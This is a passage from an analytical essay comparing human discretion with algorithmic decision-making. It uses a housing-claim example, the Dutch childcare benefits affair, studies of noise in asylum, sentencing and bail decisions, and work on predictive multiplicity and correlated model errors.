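Taken literally, Binns's definition requires something that people can't do either. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made this point in 1952 against doctors who rejected statistics on the grounds that every patient is unique. If that were true, Hill said, a doctor's experience would be useless too, because she chooses treatments by what happened to earlier patients, even if only two or three (quoted in Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

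The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer developed the argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the rule that then made American airline pilots retire at 60. Testing each pilot's health instead would still rely on generalisation, since a worrying heart trace counts against a pilot only because other people with such traces have fallen ill. The test is probably a better generalisation than age.

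Anna, the officer who accepted Leila's claim, does the same thing. She believes the hospital's letter because hospitals rarely invent admission dates, and she infers from what she knows about ill people in general that illness explains the delay.

The psychologist Gordon Allport had resisted this line of thought in 1942. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport denied that a particular delinquent from such a home therefore has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the delinquent will either offend again or not, and the pattern of his own life determines which. That may be true, but nobody deciding his case knows all the causes of his behavior, and officials need some general belief to make a prediction from what they do know about him.

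Schauer's argument seems to me decisive against the literal ideal, for people as much as for machines.

 

A more modest ideal of individual judgment includes four separate abilities. A person can notice a fact that nobody planned for, change her mind about which facts matter, weigh something other than the outcome a model predicts, or refuse to hold other people's conduct against a claimant. A machine might match a person in some of these abilities and not others.

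### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an unforeseen fact in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going close to zero, but the table doesn't record broken legs.

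Meehl accepted that experts sometimes spot such things. He still thought that we should count how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one. Suppose that over 100 Fridays the table predicts a visit every time and is right on 90. An expert departs from it on 12 Fridays. On two of them Glotz really does have a broken leg and stays at home. On the other ten the expert merely has a feeling that this week is different, and Glotz goes to the cinema on nine of them as usual. The expert gains three correct predictions and loses nine, so he ends up with 84. For yes-or-no predictions like these, departing from the table helps only if the expert is right more than half the time when he departs. (How often real officials manage this is a separate, empirical question.)

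In studies that compare formulas with experts, the formulas usually do as well as the experts or better. Recht reports a review by William Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 predictions, in which the formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases. The two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

Recht thinks that this result follows almost automatically from the way Meehl set up the contest. Both sides get the same fixed data, and the judge scores them on their average. Take everyone with a certain record, and let *q* be the share of them who go on to offend. A forecaster has to give all of them the same probability *p*. One common score is the squared error, which averages

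*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the best possible forecast is the group's rate, which experts can match but not beat. In practice, forecasters don't know *q* beforehand and have to estimate it from past data, which works badly if the population has changed. But an expert with the same data has the same problem.

The proof doesn't cover an officer who knows something that the record leaves out. Leila's hospital stay was a broken leg in this sense, because the menu at her agency had no entry for it. If the agency adds one, the program will have the fact too, and Anna will lose her advantage. An officer who sees only the same screen as the program never had that advantage. To that extent, the broken-leg argument depends on what today's forms leave out, and better forms will weaken it.

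More data won't remove it altogether, though, at least for models that learn from past claims. A form with 30 yes-or-no boxes allows more than a billion combinations, so most combinations will have no past claimants from whom to estimate *q*. The model's estimates have to rely on the assumption that each fact has roughly the same effect whatever the other facts are, and this tends to fail in odd cases. Anna doesn't need records of earlier claimants with broken legs, because she understands what a broken leg prevents people from doing. It is harder to say whether a language model can make the same inference from what it has learned elsewhere. Anna can also ring the ward and ask something that isn't on the form, as could any other person or AI system with the authority to find out more.

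### A command for every case

Perhaps better technology could produce a rule for every case before it arises. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Casey and Niblett predict a new form of law they call the micro-directive. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering all possible scenarios. Citizens would get the certainty of a rule and a standard's close fit to their circumstances.

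On the day she leaves hospital, Leila might receive the message "You have until day 42 to claim." This would be better than anything the agency has offered her so far, because she would know where she stood before filing and it wouldn't matter whether Anna or Dora got the file. It is also a serious answer to Aristotle, because a catalogue with enough entries would fit each case about as closely as his lead ruler fits the stone.

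But the machine can only work out commands from a goal, and some cases show that the goal was incomplete. Suppose a claimant has fled a violent husband and files late. The agency normally confirms claims by ringing the previous landlord, but hers is the husband's brother, and the call would tell the brother which town she has moved to. The legislators wanted claims to be easy to check, and nobody specified how much checking to give up for a claimant's safety. An officer who sees the problem can look for another way to confirm the claim. The legislature can add safety to the goal next year, and the catalogue will then deal with such cases, but somebody first had to recognise that the existing goal was wrong for this one.

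Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, make a related argument about which cases count as alike. They imagine a mortgage lender whose model predicts defaults accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't get affordable childcare. Another application comes from a couple in a district that lenders historically refused to serve, where the schools are still underfunded. A third comes from someone with none of these disadvantages. The model treats all three applications alike because their credit risk is the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that injustice explains the risk in the first two cases but not the third, and that this difference can matter morally. In their view, we ascribe likeness to cases after moral and political deliberation, and data can't settle which cases are alike.

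Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are right that someone has to make this choice, but it is less clear that someone has to make it again for every applicant. A lender could decide once to offer easier terms in districts with that history, and a program could apply the policy to everybody. They themselves suggest a blanket rule that gives applicants the benefit of the doubt while the lender gathers more information. They also acknowledge that leaving the matter to individual loan officers would let in the officers' prejudices. So their argument supports human deliberation about the standard of likeness more strongly than it supports having a person read each file. They assume that only people can deliberate in this way until trustworthy artificial general intelligence exists, which they considered a distant prospect in 2021.

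Adding boxes to a form can partly replace an officer's ability to notice a missing fact. It is less able to replace the ability to revise which facts count, because more boxes don't help an officer decide what the form is for. But once one officer raises that question, the answer can apply to thousands of people, so an agency may need only a few officers with this ability, as long as they can get a hearing.

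### Mercy

A model that predicts whether a claim is invalid assesses only its validity. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that such evaluations don't capture, and that the person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on her than about the average effect.

Some of these benefits can go into the calculation. Leila's agency already sets its threshold for refusing claims by how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it could set a higher threshold for people who would lose their home if refused. The agency can account for anything it can foresee and is willing to put a number on in this way.

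Mercy is harder to fit into a general rule or model. A parole board might decide that the rest of a dying prisoner's sentence, though deserved, is not worth enforcing, and release him so that he can spend his last weeks at home. A model might also recommend release, but on the grounds that dying men commit few crimes.

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988, with Jean Hampton), doubted that judges should have this power. If there is a good reason to treat the dying prisoner more gently, justice already requires it for every prisoner in the same position. If there is no such reason, the judge is giving away something that isn't his. A creditor may forgive a debt because the money is hers. Aristotle's equitable man is in the same position, since he takes less than he is owed even when the law is on his side. Leila's caseworker is spending public money, so the comparison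 doesn't extend to him.

Murphy's objection succeeds against mercy as a private gift from an official. It is weaker where the law directs officials to consider hardship, as in pardons and hardship clauses. An official who applies such a clause is exercising discretion in the ordinary sense and has to give reasons that would also hold for the next claimant. A predictive model has no instruction to consider anything besides the outcome it predicts. People can add one, but only for the kinds of hardship they can describe in advance.

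### Other people's records

Leila might have a different complaint about the model, which put the probability that her claim was invalid at 0.6. The figure comes from other people's claims, and she has never made an invalid one. Lawyers and philosophers sometimes express this complaint as a right to be treated as an individual.

A US court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin into the country on eight trips, though officers had caught him with drugs on only one. The sentencing judge multiplied the quantity found on that trip by eight. After Shonubi appealed successfully, prosecutors offered statistics on the amounts that other smugglers had carried through the same airport. The appeal court sent the sentence back again because the figures concerned drug trafficking generally and not Shonubi.

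Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, asks what the right protects. It must be more than a right to a personalised decision, since a model with hundreds of variables can personalise a sentence more finely than any judge. Other writers base the right on respect for autonomy. On this view, the state must presume that a citizen is law-abiding until his own conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen finds this attractive but incomplete, because it would no longer protect anyone after a conviction, when courts use risk scores in sentencing.

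Jorgensen proposes that the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. The fact that some people break the law doesn't justify placing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Her account permits prediction in principle, but only if people know which factors the state uses and can control them. Any burden they can't avoid must also bring larger benefits to those who bear it. She thinks most tools for bail and street crime fail these conditions, while some tools against white-collar crime might pass.

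Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025), objects that this turns a right about autonomy into one about distribution. She would forbid any use of predictions to justify punishment or policing. She also doubts that we can separate what people control from what they don't. COMPAS, a risk tool that many American courts use, includes questions about defendants' associates and how often they feel discouraged. People seem to have some control over both, but someone who grew up in a poor, high-crime area is more likely to give the answers that count against him.

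Both accounts put limits on human judges too. A judge who detains a man because "his type" usually reoffends is relying on other people's conduct just as the model does, and with worse records. Jorgensen's own example of cash bail makes this plain. In the figures she cites, a typical bail payment was $10,000, and the median income of people who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay was $15,109 a year. She considers the practice unfair whether a judge or a score sets the amount. So the right restricts the reasons for which the state may burden someone, and replacing the software with a person doesn't by itself satisfy it. (The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and doubts that there is a general right to a human decision.)

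One part of Jorgensen's discussion does favour looking at the individual case. She thinks it is reckless to harm someone on the basis of a belief that a little more evidence could easily overturn. Leila's score of 0.6 supports only a belief of that kind, because one call to the hospital might reduce the score to almost nothing. Using the score to select her claim for checking would delay her by a few days, whereas using it to refuse her would deny her the allowance when the agency could have made the call. Jorgensen confines her account to criminal law, though she allows that the moral interest may extend beyond it. It is hard to see why a housing agency should be free to ignore evidence that is so easy to get.

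### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of registered childcare. Parents receive the money in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the amount afterwards. For years, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid the whole of her own share, the office ruled that she was entitled to nothing and demanded back the entire year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost homes and jobs. Many parents had only missed a payment or misplaced a document. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

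Officials said that the statute left them no choice. It tied the benefit to the costs a parent had paid, and they took this to mean that a parent who had paid only part of the costs was entitled to nothing. Another provision made her liable for the whole of any amount the office reclaimed, and they took this to rule out any reduction for hardship. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. It then held that the office could set the benefit in proportion to what the parent had paid, and could weigh the consequences for her before reclaiming money. The court reinterpreted the law without waiting for parliament to amend it, so the discretion had been available all along. In a 2021 review of its own decisions, the court accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

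From 2013 the benefits office also used a predictive model to score applications for risk, and it sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why a score was high. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

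The official inquiries did not divide the losses between the model and the reading of the statute, but invented figures can show how the two interacted. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove she paid only €500 of her own €1,000 share. She has accounted for 95% of the cost. If the benefit were reduced in proportion, she would keep €8,550 and repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she repays €9,000, twenty times as much. Now suppose the model doubles her chance of a check from 5% to 10% because she is not Dutch. Her expected debt is €900. Removing only the model's bias would halve it to €450, while changing only the harsh reading to a proportional one would reduce it to €45.

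The actual proportions varied by family, and debt wasn't the only harm. The office also stopped payments during investigations and refused many parents a payment plan because it classed them as deliberately or grossly at fault. Still, the sums suggest that the reading of the statute was the main factor in how much families lost, and that the model helped determine which families lost it. The discrimination would have been wrong even if every debt had been small.

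The timing supports this view, because the office was reclaiming whole years of benefit before it introduced the model. In addition, people rather than the model identified some of the best-known victims. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and treated the parents who used it as a class, stopping their benefits without first establishing whether each of them had done anything wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and called it disproportionately harsh.

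A different rule, "pay in proportion to proven costs," would have prevented much of the harm, and a computer can apply it without individual judgment. Discretion was necessary for the parents whom that rule would still have treated badly, such as a mother whose childminding agency had falsified her paperwork, or one who would lose her home over a debt she did owe. It was also necessary for changing the rule, since somebody had to see what the all-or-nothing reading was doing to people and have the authority to abandon it.

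At least one official recognized much of this early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the office did not start compensating those parents until the end of 2019.

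## Who decides more arbitrarily, people or algorithms?

Sandra Palmen used her own judgment to recognise that a rule was ruining people. But when two cases have identical facts, the same freedom lets Anna pay Leila while Dora refuses Omar, who may never learn that a different officer would have paid him. Some psychologists and economists think such differences are so large and common that offices should often let a formula decide.

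### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical. They find it in medicine, bail, child protection, hiring and many other fields. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein use target shooting to distinguish noise from bias. A team whose shots scatter all over the target is noisy, while a team whose shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye is biased.

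Bias and noise contribute to error in the same way. Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is €10,000. In one office every underwriter quotes €12,000. In another, half of them quote €8,000 and half €12,000, so their average is exactly right, yet every quote is still €2,000 out. If the right answer is *t*, and the judgments have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

average squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + *s*².

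The first term is the bias squared, and the second is the noise squared. The second office's mistakes don't cancel out, because it loses customers when its quotes are too high and money when they are too low.

*Noise* reports that when 828 senior executives were asked how much expert judgments such as insurance quotes would differ, their median guess was 10%. The median difference between underwriters' quotes was 55%, according to a passage reproduced on Econlib. If two quotes averaged €10,000, a 55% difference would put one at €7,250 and the other at €12,750.

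Sibony and Sunstein describe three sources of noise, and Leila's agency has all of them. If Dora refuses more claims than Anna overall, that is level noise. Bram refused Leila because he was irritated that day, which is occasion noise. Pattern noise would arise if Dora were strict with former patients and lenient with parents of sick children, while Anna was the reverse. Sibony and Sunstein say pattern noise is often the largest of the three and reflects people's individual values and tastes.

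This makes the target a doubtful comparison, since Anna and Dora may disagree about where the bullseye is. The economist John Kay, in his *Book review Noise by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass R Sunstein* (2021), points to the assumption that decision problems have correct answers, which fallible people fail to reach. Kahneman's definition was narrower than the metaphor. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes him as saying that noise is variability "where you don't want it", and he thought diversity of opinion desirable in many other settings. Sunstein's *Noisy Law* (2025) similarly refers to "unjustified variability". An agency can object to the difference between Anna and Dora without knowing which of them is right, because Omar has a complaint either way. But it can't claim that making them agree would reduce error unless it knows the right answer.

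*Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, endorses Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations for reducing noise rest on a selective reading of weak studies. This criticism casts doubt on the remedies more than on the existence of noise.

### Formulas that copy people

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before the term "noise" was applied to human judgment. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons and scored each man out of 21, with one point for every favourable item in his record. Of the men with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated their parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. Burgess tested the scale on the same men he had used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it was. Meehl's 1954 book and the later review by Grove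 and colleagues gave strong evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts with the same information.

In Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas were more accurate than most of the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on a clinician's judgments and the same test scores, so its advantage was probably that it applied the clinician's usual weights to every patient, including those she had judged when she was tired.

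The clinicians saw only the test scores, so they had no chance to notice unusual facts about a patient that the scores missed. Goldberg's result is strong evidence that people apply their own policies inconsistently, but it doesn't measure what clinicians might add by talking to the patient.

### Asylum judges

Noise matters most to people who can't go elsewhere for a second answer. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 US asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Immigration court administrators assign cases to balance workloads, without regard to the merits. Yet in the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%.

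If those two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them (88 − 5). The gap in grant rates gives only the minimum disagreement, because two judges who each grant half their cases could agree on every case or on none.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues count an officer as an outlier if her grant rate differs from her office's average by more than half of that average. In one regional office, 31 of 52 officers were outliers in Chinese cases, compared with 3 of 42 in another. But this measure exaggerates the contrast between the offices. The first office granted 15% of Chinese claims on average, so an officer became an outlier by granting under 7.5% or over 22.5%. The second granted 72%, so an officer could become an outlier only by granting under 36%. Luck also matters, because the study included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer with 25 cases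 and a steady 15% chance of granting each one would count as an outlier about a quarter of the time.

But luck can't account for the extremes. In the first office, officers' grant rates ranged from 0% to 68%, and one officer had decided 273 Chinese cases without granting any. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think offices may differ partly because people with weaker claims settle in particular parts of the country, but this can't explain the differences among officers in the same office.

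The gaps between judges in the same court have lasted. In 2007 one judge in New York denied 9.5% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%, according to TRAC, a research project that publishes US immigration court records. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that over six years, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York and from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco. TRAC warns that judges' caseloads differ, for instance in applicants' nationalities and in how many applicants have lawyers.

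Soon after *Refugee Roulette*, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky feared that politicians might respond to such figures by firing the judges they considered outliers, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. He thought this would badly damage judges' independence. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges whom the government fired or who resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of those on the bench at the end of 2024. In June 2026 the courts granted asylum in 5.5% of cases. If every judge moves towards refusing everyone, the gap between judges has to shrink, but that consistency doesn't show whether the people they refuse are refugees.

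### Sentencing with and without guidelines

American criminal courts have tried to reduce noise, the variation between judges deciding the same case. In a 1974 study, 50 federal judges read identical files, and their sentences for one extortion case ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In a later study, 208 federal judges sentenced defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. Sibony and Sunstein report that the average sentence was seven years and the typical difference between two judges was three and a half years.

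These judges all read the same files, so the cases can't explain why their decisions differed. But their decisions sent nobody to prison, and judges may be more careful with real people.

Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. From late 1987, guidelines gave federal judges a narrow range for each combination of offence and criminal record. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith measured the effect in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). The expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in the first years afterwards. The guidelines helped, but less than one might expect from binding rules.

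In *United States v Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities between judges had roughly doubled. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences about three months longer under the binding guidelines and about six months longer after the change.

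This is good evidence that discretion increases variation, but some of the variation may have been an improvement. The federal sentencing guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, a ratio that many judges thought indefensible. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio. Some did and others didn't, so disparities between judges grew. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. Measuring only differences between judges would not have revealed any problem with the old ratio if every judge had applied it.

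Guidelines also leave some discretion that such studies don't measure. A prosecutor who chooses between two charges now determines a large part of the sentence before the judge sees the case, much as prosecutors did under North Carolina's mandatory death penalty.

### Bail in New York

Bail is a good test of prediction because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and the court later finds out. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and compared its choices with the judges' decisions.

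Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 73, and both receive similar defendants. The model picks ten of the lenient judge's 83 to jail. Because all 83 were actually released, the researchers know how many of the remaining 73 missed court and can compare them with the strict judge's 73. In these comparisons, the defendants left after the model's selection missed court less often than those the strict judges released.

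Kleinberg and colleagues used this comparison to check a larger simulation, which produced their headline results. They used "crime" as shorthand for the outcome they were predicting, mainly failure to appear. The model could have cut "crime" by up to 24.7% by releasing as many people as the judges did but choosing different ones. Alternatively, it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing "crime". They also repeated Goldberg's method by training a second model on the judges' decisions, and that model did better than the judges.

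Those figures come from a simulation with old data, in which every judge obeys the model. Later work supports a weaker conclusion about the judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan reexamined New York bail decisions, allowing for judges who know things the data leave out and who weigh each kind of mistake differently. He still found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. The other judges may have made them too, but the finding doesn't establish that judges in general do.

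Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), found that judges in North Carolina were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed in their police photographs, even after accounting for the charge and the predicted risk. Such a preference is a rule of sorts rather than random variation, though presumably nobody would have written it down.

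### The magistrates' hidden rules

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At each hearing, the magistrate either released the person on a personal bond, a promise to return to court, or required money before release. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

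For each magistrate, a program searched for short decision trees that reproduced her choices. Each tree was a sequence of up to five yes-or-no questions about such things as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge. The program kept every tree that was within 1% of the best. About 18% of decisions fit none of their magistrate's trees. The researchers set those decisions aside and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

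The 85% figure overstates how well the trees match the decisions, because the researchers had already removed the cases that the first trees got wrong. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining 82% matches about 70% of all the decisions. Before the exclusions, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 61% for one magistrate to 99% for another.

Even so, the study suggests that magistrates follow hidden rules more than whim. In matched pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision about 76% of the time, and two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Decision trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Manchanda and colleagues call the 55% close to random guessing, but that comparison holds only if about half the matched cases ended in a personal bond. Two magistrates who each granted bonds at random in 17.5% of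 cases would agree about 71% of the time, so the difference between 76% and 55% is more informative than how far either is from 50%.

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues found that asylum judges are also predictable, and they considered this a concern in itself. If a model can predict the outcome of a case before the judge has heard much of it, the hearing may make little difference.

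In Kahneman's terms, the Houston results are still mostly level and pattern noise, because a defendant's freedom depends on which magistrate is on duty. The defendant has no reason to care whether a rule or a mood kept her in jail. The difference matters a great deal to the county, which can publish a stable rule, ask the magistrate to defend it, and decide whether everyone should follow it, but can't do the same with a bad mood.

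### Were the cases really alike?

Manchanda and colleagues read the files for 100 of the decisions that fitted none of the trees. Each was explained by an error in the records, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had heard but was missing from the data. One man had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two family assault cases with the same codes, the magistrate released one defendant and required money from the other, who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit a three-month-old baby.

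Manchanda and colleagues call these cases noise in their data. From the magistrate's point of view, many of them look like proper uses of discretion. Some may not have been, because the researchers relied on the magistrates' own written reasons, and someone who has decided on impulse can usually find a detail in the file to justify it.

Variation counts as noise only if the cases were alike in every relevant way, including ways nobody recorded. Random assignment helps because, over hundreds of cases, the unrecorded facts should average out between judges. In Houston they may not have averaged out fully. A program that guessed the magistrate from the facts of the case was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so the magistrates were getting somewhat different defendants.

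A famous study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues found that favourable rulings dropped steadily during each session and recovered after the judges took a break (recounted in Bonicalzi 2022, *A matter of justice*). The popular explanation was hunger or fatigue. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session and lose more often anyway. Part of the apparent occasion noise may therefore have come from differences between the cases.

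More data also cannot fully settle which differences are relevant. A statistician can measure how often Anna and Dora disagree, but that rate doesn't show which of them has understood the purpose of the good-cause clause.

### Equally accurate, different answers

Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as noise-free because the same input should produce the same output. This is true of coded rules, and of predictive models once their developers have finalized them. A large language model usually generates text partly by chance, so its output may differ when it is given the same file twice. And even when a predictive model is consistent, its developers' choice of that model over others can be close to arbitrary.

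In the Houston study, the program found 1,188 decision trees within 1% of the best for one magistrate. For another, one of the leading trees used age, while a second used a medical condition instead. So we can know that a magistrate is predictable and still not know which rule she follows. If a county replaced her with one of these trees, some defendants would go free or stay in jail depending on which tree the county happened to pick.

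Equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Suppose Leila's agency tests two models on 100 old claims. Model A relies mostly on how late the claim was, and model B mostly on whether the claimant has had a claim refused before. Each gets ten claims wrong, but they share only four of those mistakes, so each is wrong about six claims that the other gets right. Both models are 90% accurate, yet they disagree about twelve claims. Omar now files very late but has never had a claim refused. Model A refuses his claim and model B accepts it, and the agency can't use accuracy on the old claims to choose between them.

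When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that each have an error rate *e* can therefore disagree in at most 2*e* of cases. That limit is 20% for models that are 90% accurate and 70% for models that are 65% accurate, which is roughly the accuracy of tools for predicting reoffending. The choice of model can thus change more decisions when the outcome is harder to predict.

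In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun used records of defendants from Florida to compare every simple scoring model whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. For 44% of the defendants, at least one of these models made a different prediction from the best one. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper, Lee and colleagues retrained models many times on random samples of the same data. Nearly all the models agreed about some people but split almost evenly on others, whose predictions therefore depended on which sample the model happened to be trained on.

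Human noise and multiplicity are therefore quite similar, except that luck enters at different times. At a human office, Omar's outcome depends on who happens to be assigned his file. With a model, the developers fixed his outcome before he applied, when they chose which model to use, so he gets the same answer if he applies again with the same facts.

### Ten employers

Creel and Hellman think a single employer who uses a silly criterion wrongs nobody, but they object when one employer after another makes the same error about the same person.

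Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 0.2 chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reject her with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in ten million. If all ten use one shared system with the same error rate, they all reject her one time in five. The average number of wrongful rejections is two out of ten in both cases, but the shared system concentrates them on the same people.

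Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100 used the same company's screening software in 2021. They doubt that more competition among suppliers would solve the problem, because rival companies often train their models on the same few datasets, so the models pick up the same quirks. In one of their examples, a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which was printed on images from the scanner used for the sickest patients.

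*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An employer who switches to a different company's model may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

But human employers' decisions aren't independent either. Suppose one qualified applicant in ten has a long gap in her work history, and each employer rejects such people with probability 0.92 and everyone else with probability 0.12. The average rejection rate is still 0.2, but about one qualified applicant in 23 is rejected everywhere, even though no software is involved. Employers who share a hidden rule can shut someone out nearly as thoroughly as a common program can, and the rule is harder to find. A fair comparison would set the shared system against one in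 23, not against the one in ten million expected if employers decided independently.

Creel and Hellman conclude that excluding people from a large part of the job or credit market needs a justification, and that an arbitrary criterion can't provide one. A criterion that predicts good work provides a weak justification, which may not be enough if the same people are rejected everywhere. This seems right for employers. The problem is worse with a housing agency, because it is the only one Leila can apply to and an error in its program affects everybody in her situation at once. But one successful appeal can expose a program error that affects thousands of people, while an appeal against Bram's temper can reveal a problem only in his own decisions.

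*When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that software mostly replaces a whole office rather than a lone official. Bureaucracies developed procedures, written reasons and appeals because individuals are inconsistent. If an agency drops these safeguards along with its staff, claimants may be no better protected than before, even if the model is more consistent than the average caseworker.

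### Drawing lots among models

Creel and Hellman propose using random selection to keep employers from all repeating the same error. Each employer would keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each applicant. Suppose there are three such models, and only one wrongly rejects Alice. If ten employers all use that model, all ten reject her. If each employer independently picks one of the three at random, all ten reject her about once in 59,000 times. The employers lose little or nothing, because the models are about equally accurate.

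Randomising among three models does nothing for an applicant whom all three reject, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that there are many such people. It also depends on employers, who have little reason to do it because they gain nothing from it and no single employer does visible harm by using only the best model. A regulator would probably have to require it.

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas suggest in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that when many models are equally accurate, a company can choose the one that rejects the fewest women or the one that is easiest to explain. Drawing lots among all the models would give up that choice. The company could combine the two approaches by first removing the models that do worse on such criteria, then drawing lots among the rest.

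Omar raises the most obvious objection, that randomisation deliberately gives different answers to people with identical applications, which is what everybody complained about in the asylum courts. Creel and Hellman can reply that jobs are scarce. An employer with one vacancy and ten equally good applicants has to disappoint nine of them, and chance spreads the disappointment better than a quirk in a model does. I find that reply persuasive for jobs, as it was for moose.

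It fails for late claims, because the agency can pay every valid one. Cooper, Lee and colleagues suggest a better approach for such cases, in which the system declines to answer when its retrained models disagree too much. If two equally good models disagree about Leila, her data aren't enough to determine whether her claim is valid. Instead of drawing lots between the models, the agency could ring the hospital to check her claim.

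## When people override an algorithm, are they right?

An officer who rings the hospital may accept a claim that the agency's software recommended refusing. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If the hospital confirms Leila's dates, Anna's override is a good one. But she may also make worse ones, like the expert who imagined more broken legs than he found. To know whether overrides help overall, someone has to count the good and bad ones, but the decisions themselves often make it impossible to collect the evidence needed to tell them apart.

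### The outcome nobody sees

In the New York bail study, nobody learned whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court. Similarly, when Dora refuses a claim at the housing agency and the claimant gives up, nobody learns whether she was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

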